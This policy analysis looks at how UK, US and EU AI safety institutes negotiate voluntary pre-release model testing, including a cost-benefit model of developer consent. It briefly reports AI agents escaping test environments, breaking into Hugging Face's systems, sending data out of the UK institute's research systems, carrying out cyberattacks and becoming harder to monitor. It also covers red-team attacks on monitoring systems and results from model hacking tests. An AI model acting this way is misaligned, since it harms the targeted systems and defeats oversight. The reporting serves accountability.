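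The institutes also differ in how much of a test they control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to design an evaluation from control over resources such as computing, data and access to the model. It examines the three joint exercises that the international network of institutes has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. The UK institute is one of the leaders among institutes, but in its dealings with developers it is closer to Kenya's position, since it can design any test it likes but needs someone else to supply the model.

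### Access in 2026

The UK institute was still getting early access to models in 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that these included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the tests. The first were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges.

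They also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tests had become much more demanding since 2024, but the published account of the Mythos Preview test, like those of 2024, omits how many days the testers had.

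In the United States the terms became more explicit but remained optional. Under an executive order summarised in July by the law firm Mintz (2026), developers may give government agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order applies to models that cross a threshold of hacking ability, which the government will measure with classified tests. It expressly rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Because the 30 days are a maximum, a developer could offer only a few hours and still be within the framework, whereas the European code sets a minimum of 20 business days.

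Access has deepened most for private evaluators, who have begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessments" for arrangements in which independent evaluators have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as its own employees do. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

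The second was an investigation into how OpenAI's models behaved when they escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For this, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Since then the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei has promised a continuing arrangement.

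These visits bear on whether companies would agree to inspection as well as testing, a question the comparison of instruments left open. By 2026 two companies had agreed to something close to inspection, though with private evaluators and for short periods. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of the trend in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They point out that companies still largely decide what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees, and report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

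The second premise is right in a narrow sense, since testing began without legal compulsion and continued for three years. But the institutes have had to seek developers' consent again for each new model, each time on terms that the developer could change.

### Why a developer agrees

A simple model helps to show when a company will say yes. Suppose that a government test brings the developer a benefit B, such as an early warning of a flaw or a better reputation. Let S be the expected cost of refusing, which could take the form of bad publicity, lost government contracts or a stricter law. The test costs the developer C in delay and staff time. There is also a chance p that the testers will publish a damaging finding, which would cost the company L. The developer agrees if

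B + S > C + pL

The units in this example are invented. Let B = 3, S = 2, C = 1 and L = 20. If p is 0.1, the left side is 3 + 2 = 5 and the right side is 1 + (0.1 × 20) = 3, so the developer agrees. If p is 0.25, the right side rises to 1 + 5 = 6, so the developer refuses. The two sides are equal at p = 0.2, where 5 = 1 + (0.2 × 20). In general, the threshold is (B + S − C) ÷ L, and the developer refuses whenever it thinks a damaging publication is more likely than that.

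A legal penalty for refusing would raise S. Each extra unit of S raises the threshold by 1 ÷ L, or 0.05 here. If a law added an expected penalty of 5 units, S would be 7 and the threshold would be 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a law that nobody enforces adds little. For the developer to accept a test that was certain to end in a damaging publication, S would have to be more than 18.

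The table starts from the developer that refused and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | B + S | C + pL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of damaging publication is 0.25 | 5 | 6 | Refuses |
| A law adds 5 to the expected cost of refusing | 10 | 6 | Agrees |
| The institute publishes less, so the chance falls to 0.1 | 5 | 3 | Agrees |
| Learning of the flaw early is worth 2 more to the developer | 7 | 6 | Agrees |

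An institute without legal powers can easily bring about the change in the third row, but not the one in the second. The chance of a damaging publication is the chance that testers find something serious multiplied by the chance that they publish it. If each is 0.5, the product is 0.25. If the institute told developers it would publish only one serious finding in five, the product would fall to 0.1 and the developer would agree, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

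A second unwelcome result is that the models most in need of a test are the most likely to go without one, because a developer that privately suspects its model has a serious fault will put p higher than one that does not. The last row of the table is a partial answer, since a developer that suspects a fault may also gain more from finding it before its customers do. This incentive is strongest for flaws that engineers can repair quickly, such as a hole in a safety filter. It is weaker when the fault is that the model is too capable in some dangerous field, because the remedy might be to withhold the model.

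The model treats the test as all or nothing, but a real developer can agree to a test and then offer only four days of black-box access. This limits what a legal penalty could achieve, because a company that grants access to avoid a fine has no reason to switch off the filters or send an engineer to explain the results unless the law requires those things too.

### The pressure on findings

An institute that depends on consent has to consider its access to the next model as well as the current one. If it knows what would annoy a developer, it may hold back without being threatened. Brundage and colleagues warn that all outside evaluators may feel pressure to avoid or soften damaging findings because their future access depends on cooperation. Adan and colleagues cite a similar point from the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued that dependence on a company's resources can compromise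 research even when the company never censors anything.

Financial auditing is the usual example of the risk in depending on the company being examined. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Taxpayers fund government institutes, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. But they have fewer alternatives than an auditor, which can find other clients if it displeases one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an institute that lost access to two or three of them would have little left to test before release.

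Such pressure could affect a test long before anyone drafts a report, for instance when testers choose which risks to examine. It could also affect how they publish the results. When the UK institute released its first results in May 2024, it identified the models by colour instead of by name, though all of them were already publicly available. There can be good reasons for that, such as keeping readers from treating an early experiment as a ranking. But withholding the names still made L close to zero for every company involved.

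However, the institutes have published findings that developers would presumably have preferred to keep quiet. They reported that they could routinely defeat Claude's safeguards, and they named the model. The Mythos results are weaker evidence of this, because showing that a model is highly capable does not obviously hurt the company that sells it.

A better example is the UK institute's disclosure of the unsanctioned actions that agents took during its tests in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. The institute then published a full technical report, although the affair embarrassed both the institute and the companies whose models had misbehaved. A body intent on pleasing developers could have dealt with it privately.

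These cases show that dependence on consent does not completely silence testers. How often it does is unknown, because the public cannot tell when an institute has softened or withheld a finding. The US institute's recent silence does not settle the question, since pressure from either the White House or companies could explain it.

Several researchers want evaluators and companies to agree on publication terms before testing starts. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a deletion affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. Both ideas would make results more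 trustworthy, but they would also raise p. In the model above, a developer close to the threshold would then refuse, unless something else made refusal less attractive.

### What governments can offer or threaten

Developers also want things from governments, which has given the institutes more bargaining power than their legal position suggests. Part of that power comes from what the institutes know. Stephenson Harwood points out that the UK institute has run hacking tests since 2023 and can compare a new model with its predecessors on the same tasks. It can also call on colleagues in the security services. American agencies will have classified tests that no private firm could offer. In the model, this raises B. The advantage may shrink as private evaluators improve, because a company that can cite METR's approval needs the government's less. Anthropic has also set up an evaluation practice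 with the consulting firm Accenture.

Companies' concern for their reputations has been less effective at securing access. It did not lead Google to give the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the public learned this only because journalists kept asking. A company's reputation suffers from a broken promise only if people can tell the promise was broken, and the promises made at Bletchley were too vague for anyone to tell.

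Governments are also large customers, and the American government has used that position to put heavy pressure on a supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over safeguards on the military use of its technology. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors and their partners to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. That order threatened far more of the company's business than the loss of its federal contracts did.

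In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that the government could not use national security as a pretext to punish its critics, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic while calling it a danger. However, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that on 3 September a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

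The quarrel was over the government's demand that Anthropic loosen restrictions on its technology, not over access for testers. It is still relevant because any American developer deciding whether to refuse a government request now knows what the consequences might be. The British government has no comparable power over companies based in California, as its institute's 17-day loss of access in September 2026 suggests.

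The threat of legislation may matter most. Araujo and colleagues thought that the institutes' place inside government had probably helped them negotiate access, since companies that refused would risk stricter enforcement later. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", in which people cooperate voluntarily because they expect to be compelled if they don't. If this is right, testing still depended on the power of parliaments and presidents, even though the institutes had no legal powers of their own.

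American lawmakers have made the threat more concrete. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced models. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the penalty for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. A draft House bill of June 2026 proposed audits by licensed private bodies and a fine of $1 million per violation. That is a much smaller deterrent for companies of this size, but some in the industry still objected, mainly to the audits and the demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

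The bipartisan FRONTIER Act followed in July and would require the largest developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months. In a statement, Rep. Obernolte's office also promised them a single national standard, which would spare them from facing different rules in each state. Illinois has already gone further than Congress and will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The threat of legislation also has public support. Kalkar and colleagues cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development.

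In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. In a joint statement on 5 December they said that they had limited access to those findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone devise new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They may have planned these precautions before the agency approached them, so it is hard to know how much the informal request achieved.

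## Staff, money and time before legislation

A government that relies on companies' consent can start work as soon as they agree, whereas new legal powers usually require a bill first. According to the argument from fit, testing therefore let the new bodies recruit specialists quickly and act before any law existed. British records from 2023 and 2024 confirm that the UK institute did both. It is harder to establish that testing was the reason, because the money, the Prime Minister's support and an international summit all came in the same few months.

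### How Britain built a team

The British government announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023. According to Computer Weekly, its job was to do safety research and advise ministers on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started in June. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that when he started, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and just one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had interrupted a PhD to join the department in April.

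Hogarth tracked recruitment by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total passed 50 after 11 weeks, about 17 times the starting figure, and had reached 150 by 30 October, according to the second progress report (Hogarth, 2023). This measure makes a team with a few senior academics look larger, since one professor can add as many years as several young engineers. The research director, Yarin Gal, also kept his post at Oxford. The head count grew less, but still rapidly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had added 23 researchers since October, according to its *Third progress report* in early 2024. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, under a third of today's number.

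Outside organisations did some of the work that the taskforce could not yet do. ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became METR, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on hacking risks, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October. After almost eight months of operation, and about ten months after the government announced the taskforce, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing models before release.

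The government also spent money on computing. Downing Street's data science team supplied the taskforce with machines for its early research. The taskforce supported the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that did not yet exist when Computer Weekly described the plans. Testing could begin without Isambard-AI because the models ran on the developers' own computers.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that in the summer of 2023 the UK government first asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have let officials run the models themselves. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust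 its model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the testing and that the testers would keep classified information out of their questions. For example, a tester could ask for help with a harmless virus, on the theory that a model able to give detailed advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one.

The developers therefore supplied much of the computing as well as the models, which made testing cheaper for governments and left them more dependent on the companies. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could probably be done only inside the companies.

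The UK institute's funding has remained large for such a body. In December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, put it at £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter. She compared it with the more than £2 trillion that she said the world spends on AI each year. The UK figure is roughly $100 million, about ten times the American institute's allocation and a wider gap than ABC News reported.

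### Why specialists joined

Quick recruitment supports the argument from fit only if testing helped attract specialists. They had several reasons to join, and most of those reasons would also have applied to another kind of agency.

Government pay gave candidates a reason not to join. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023, according to a TIME profile. The AI Security Institute says it has tried to narrow the gap by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the basic salary in technical jobs. Such an allowance can keep a willing candidate from dropping out, but the taskforce was subject to the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of its department, so it could hardly have outbid the companies.

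Leung said she moved for the chance to shape how AI is governed, and because she wanted decisions about it to come from outside the companies. Hogarth gave a similar account of his other recruits. People who accept less money usually mean what they say about their motives, although they seldom mention status. But anyone who shares Leung's aim of moving decisions out of the companies ought to find a regulator that can make binding decisions more attractive than an agency that can only advise.

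The taskforce was also unusually prestigious for a new government team. Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister as well as to the technology secretary. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A researcher who joined in September, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, could expect world leaders to see the results. This appeal didn't depend on testing either, since a new licensing authority with the same chair, advisers and summit would have had it too.

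Hogarth's team credited its speed to working like a start-up. The government had modelled the taskforce on the unit that bought Britain's COVID vaccines. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came to the taskforce from the Prime Minister's private office. He had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and knew how to get things done in Whitehall. But the taskforce followed the normal rules on appointments and conflicts of interest. Security vetting still limits whom the institute can place in some jobs. The usual clearances call for two or more years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level calls for ten or more.

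Of the things that attracted recruits, the technical work was the most closely tied to testing. The taskforce promised researchers the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including deep access to the companies' models. People skilled in experimenting on such models had an obvious reason to prefer this to drafting guidance. The early recruits included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, and probably few of them would have joined an office that only collected incident reports.

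The American institute's staff tested the same models as their British counterparts and collaborated with them on reports, so the work was similarly attractive to specialists. Yet the American institute stayed tiny, while the British one grew to more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is rough, since differences in budget, hiring rules or political support could explain the gap, but it shows that interesting work was not enough to build a large team. Rajkumar's case also suggests that other factors mattered, since he joined DSIT a month before the companies agreed to let the government test their models. Testing probably influenced which specialists joined the British institute more than how quickly it could hire them.

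### Whether testing or the testers came first

Setting the main decisions beside the appointments shows which came first in Britain.

| Date | Decisions and tests | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces the taskforce with £100 million | Rajkumar joins DSIT |
| May 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agree to provide models for testing before release | |
| June 2023 | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announces the agreement | Hogarth arrives as chair |
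| September 2023 | Taskforce describes its mission as evaluating risks from frontier AI | Taskforce names Gal as research director |
| October 2023 | | Leung joins from OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Institute opens, with evaluation as its first function | |
| Early 2024 | Institute reports that testing before release has begun | 23 researchers have joined since October |

When the companies' chief executives visited Downing Street in May, Sunak surprised them by raising the dangers of AI, and he persuaded each to give his government early access so that the taskforce could run tests. The taskforce had almost no researchers at the time. The government later asked for model weights, which also suggests that it committed to testing before it knew what tests required, since an experienced evaluator could have told it that a chat interface was enough to start with.

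The UK government decided that its institute would test models and then hired people who could do it, so the need to keep a research team busy cannot explain the choice.

Still, people who believed in testing may well have persuaded the government to adopt it and only later helped to carry it out, so the order of appointments does not settle who had influence. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar, who joined a month before the Downing Street meeting, had shaped many of the government's early efforts on AI safety. Other specialists advised the government without being on its staff. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had co-founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, whose tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed that outsiders could test models before release.

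New staff and partners had more say over which tests to run, but the institute's reputation only partly reflects the people it hired. In October 2023 it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, at the same time as Leung, according to techUK (2024). She and the secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project gave it expertise in social effects almost from the start. Yet it became known for testing hacking and biological risks, which most concerned the security officials around it.

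Staff in the United States had more room to choose. The executive order of 30 October 2023 asked NIST mainly for guidelines, including guidance to developers on red-teaming their own models. When the administration appointed the institute's leaders in early 2024, VentureBeat noted that it had disclosed few details about how the institute would work or be funded. The institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. President Biden did not give it the task of safety-testing new frontier models until October, in a national security memorandum.

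American officials had arranged access to models before the president formally told them to test any. This is better evidence than anything in the British record that an agency without legal powers chose testing on its own initiative. But the American case is not independent, because the British had been testing for months by then and the two institutes were already partners. The Americans could see that companies would hand over models to a body that had no right to demand them.

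### The American institute on $10 million

The US institute began with new duties and very little money. In January 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million to help set it up. NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion for all its work, from atomic clocks to building safety. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* that spending limits Congress had set in 2023 were making it harder for NIST to carry out the president's order. Robusto (2025), in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, called NIST "chronically underfunded" and urged Congress to grant its request for another $47.7 million for AI. Robusto was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, but TIME's description of the institute's offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy supports the complaint.

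President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the institute in place. A month later, the administration prepared to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees, starting with those still on probation, which usually lasts for a federal employee's first year. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires still on probation, so they were easy to dismiss. Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for".

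The losses were smaller than Fortune had warned they might be. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* reports 73 layoffs across NIST and says the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. The institute survived and was renamed that June, with a new emphasis on innovation and competitiveness.

Its leadership has remained unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help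 run the institute. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Even OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, ABC News reported.

Money and political backing cannot explain why both countries chose testing, since the American institute had little of either and kept testing under a president who had revoked the order behind it. They can help explain how thorough British testing became, but the reason for the choice itself must be something the two countries shared. Both agencies lacked legal powers, which the argument from fit depends on, but they also dealt with the same companies and could use the same testing methods.

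### Waiting for a law

In March 2023, before Britain had an AI taskforce, the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The government proposed not to legislate at first because it thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but lost power before doing so.

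The Labour government that replaced it in July 2024 repeated its promise of binding rules in its first King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws. More than two years later it had not introduced them, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Parliament did pass the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power as of October 2026.

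Meanwhile, the UK institute had been testing models for more than two years. Testing did let Britain act without a law, since a taskforce that waited for a frontier AI bill would still have been waiting three and a half years after its creation. But these dates are weak evidence of how long a law must take. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in 2020 within a week because ministers considered it urgent. A frontier AI bill would have been more complicated and needed much longer, but a government with Labour's majority could have passed one in two years if it had made this a priority.

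The response to the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 shows that a government can provide money, staff and guidance quickly but tends to leave legal powers for later. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, in a statement to Parliament on the incidents, the minister pointed to £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, as well as new guidance on using agents securely (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The minister also said that the institute would supply evidence and expertise, but the statement gave it no new powers.

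Legal measures followed more slowly. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would come later, along with an industry consultation. Companies could therefore wait a long time to learn what the amendment required of them.

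This sequence partly supports the argument from fit, since the government started with measures that needed no legislation. But the new money went to incident response and biosecurity, so a need for speed alone does not lead a government to testing.

The American record is a bigger problem for the argument. Biden's order asked NIST for guidelines, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to impose a reporting duty on developers of the largest models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Companies above it had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their own safety tests. The order gave the department 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the duty.

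The institute signed its first testing agreements seven months after that deadline. The United States therefore had a compulsory instrument available sooner than voluntary testing, because the president could use an existing law. Mandatory reporting needs legal authority, as stated in the comparison of instruments, but a government may already have that authority, and using it can be faster than negotiating with companies one at a time.

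Any later president could cancel the reporting duty by revoking Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The institute, which had never had the power to demand anything, went on testing. Voluntary testing was slower to start than the reporting duty but better able to survive a change of government, because the agreements with developers did not depend on the order. Making the reporting duty harder to remove would have required Congress to legislate.

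### Powers withheld by choice

The argument from fit takes the institutes' lack of legal powers as given. But governments set them up without those powers, and critics can object that they did so because they did not want to regulate AI companies. Ministers with that attitude would still want the institutes to do something serious and visible, and testing meets this need well. On this view, reluctance to regulate caused both the lack of powers and the choice of testing, and neither caused the other.

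Much in British policy supports this objection. The white paper rejected immediate legislation a month before the taskforce existed. TIME pointed out that Sunak's Conservatives wanted only light regulation even while they warned of the gravest risks. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the government had concentrated on the economic benefits of AI, though it acknowledged important steps against some risks, especially to national security.

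The American evidence fits the objection less well. The Biden administration compelled AI companies to report to the Commerce Department, yet it created a testing institute that relied on consent and had no power to collect those reports. A general dislike of regulation cannot explain that arrangement. A more likely explanation is that officials expected companies and scientists to cooperate more openly with a body that could not punish them. That would be a reason to keep testing voluntary even while regulating in other ways.

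Political attitudes have also changed more than the institutes' work has. Two American presidents and three British prime ministers have overseen testing since 2023. One president imposed duties on developers and the other revoked them, while Britain elected a Labour government that had promised binding rules. All of these governments continued testing without giving the institutes legal powers. If reluctance to regulate were the whole explanation, testing should have declined when governments became more willing to legislate. It may have continued because it suited the institutes, but the staff and agreements already in place by then would also have protected it.

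Defenders of institutional fit reply that even if ministers deliberately withheld powers, an agency's staff still had to choose what to do without them. A body that may not license, fine or inspect can still write guidance, run a reporting line, do basic research or test models. Ministers' reluctance to regulate explains why staff had only these options, but not why they chose testing from among them.

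This reply is persuasive in the American case, because the institute's leaders had about six months between their appointment and the first testing agreements, and their instructions left them some freedom. It fails in its original form for Britain, because Sunak had secured access for testing before the staff arrived, so they had no such choice to make. It can be restated as a claim about ministers, who had ruled out regulation for the time being but still had to decide what the taskforce would do. Testing suited Sunak as much as it suited any official, because it could begin before a bill was ready and was likely to produce results in time for a summit in November.

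The restated reply answers the objection but explains less than the original argument did. Governments first made a political decision not to regulate, so institutional fit can't explain the absence of regulation. At most, it explains what they did next, for which the companies' preferences and the quality of the evidence from testing are rival explanations.

Relying on companies' consent for testing may also have made governments more reluctant to legislate. After the dispute over model weights in 2023, British officials decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them for deeper access. Irving later told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". A government that depends on companies' cooperation risks losing it by proposing a law they dislike. If so, by 2026 voluntary testing was partly why the agencies still lacked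 legal powers, even if that lack had been one reason for adopting it in 2023.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar case against a testing law, though he was concerned with more than the institute's tests. He argued that Britain needs foreign models to deal with the risks that AI creates, and that a British ban or delay could affect every business that uses them. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, he also argued that no country could solve the problem by legislating alone, since the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China. Agreement among several governments would weaken that argument, because a developer could not easily withdraw from all their markets. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safeguards, including a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its prime minister, Andy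 Burnham, wants the talks to cover independent verification and has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before they finish.

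## What other agencies did, with and without legal powers

The British and American institutes both lacked legal powers and both tested models, so their example doesn't show what an agency with such powers would have done. Agencies elsewhere vary more. If a lack of legal powers explains testing, agencies that can give companies orders should test less than agencies that can't. A lack of powers isn't necessary for testing if an agency that has them also tests, and it isn't sufficient if an agency without them does something else.

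In this section, an agency has legal powers if it can demand something of an AI developer and have a refusal punished. Testing is central to an agency's work if it takes the largest identifiable share of the agency's budget or staff for advanced AI. Few agencies publish these figures. For those that don't, testing is central if most of what the agency publishes or decides about advanced AI concerns tests that it runs, builds or uses to decide whether a model may go on sale. Guides that tell companies how to test do not count.

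### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest example of what the UK institute would be with legal powers. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had a unit for AI safety, called evaluations a core activity and had received €46.5 million in set-up funding. It is also a regulator under the EU's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, try to defeat their safeguards and report serious incidents.

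For the first year, the AI Office could only discuss these duties with companies. On 2 August 2026 it gained the powers to enforce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence backed by fines.

| Power | What the AI Office or the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence | The request concerns a general-purpose model |
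| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it directly or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | Documents have proved insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The developer has broken the rules, or the model poses a serious systemic risk |
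| Fine a developer (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, refusing access for an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Developers face no such penalty for refusing to give the UK institute access to a model.

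The access is also deeper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission may also make the developer turn off any logs that would record the testers' work. When British officials asked for weights in 2023, the companies refused, and the officials had to negotiate the ban on logs. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act.

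European legislators gave the AI Office both legal authority and the power to test models, so they clearly did not regard testing as a substitute for authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may test a model to check compliance only where the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can test sooner when investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientists.

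So far the office has mostly asked questions. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

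dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems had slipped out of control and carried out several cyberattacks. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from that autumn in which campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not yet taken those steps.

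The AI Office's staffing also suggests that testing is not yet its main activity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people, about a third as many as the UK institute has in technical roles. The office had more than 125 employees in 2025. By the definition above, it is an agency that has legal powers and does not have testing at the center of its work.

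That placing may not last. In 2025 the office advertised about €9 million of contracts for outside firms to build evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts' advice on evaluations inside the companies. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams at the companies. Four months is also a short time in which to judge a regulator. Christoph recalls that when the EU began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year.

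Even with all these powers, the office depends on the companies for judgments about safety as well as for access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require them to disclose these as decisions. An agency that wanted to challenge such choices would need its own testers, so even a regulator with strong legal powers has a reason to test models.

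### China's tests before release

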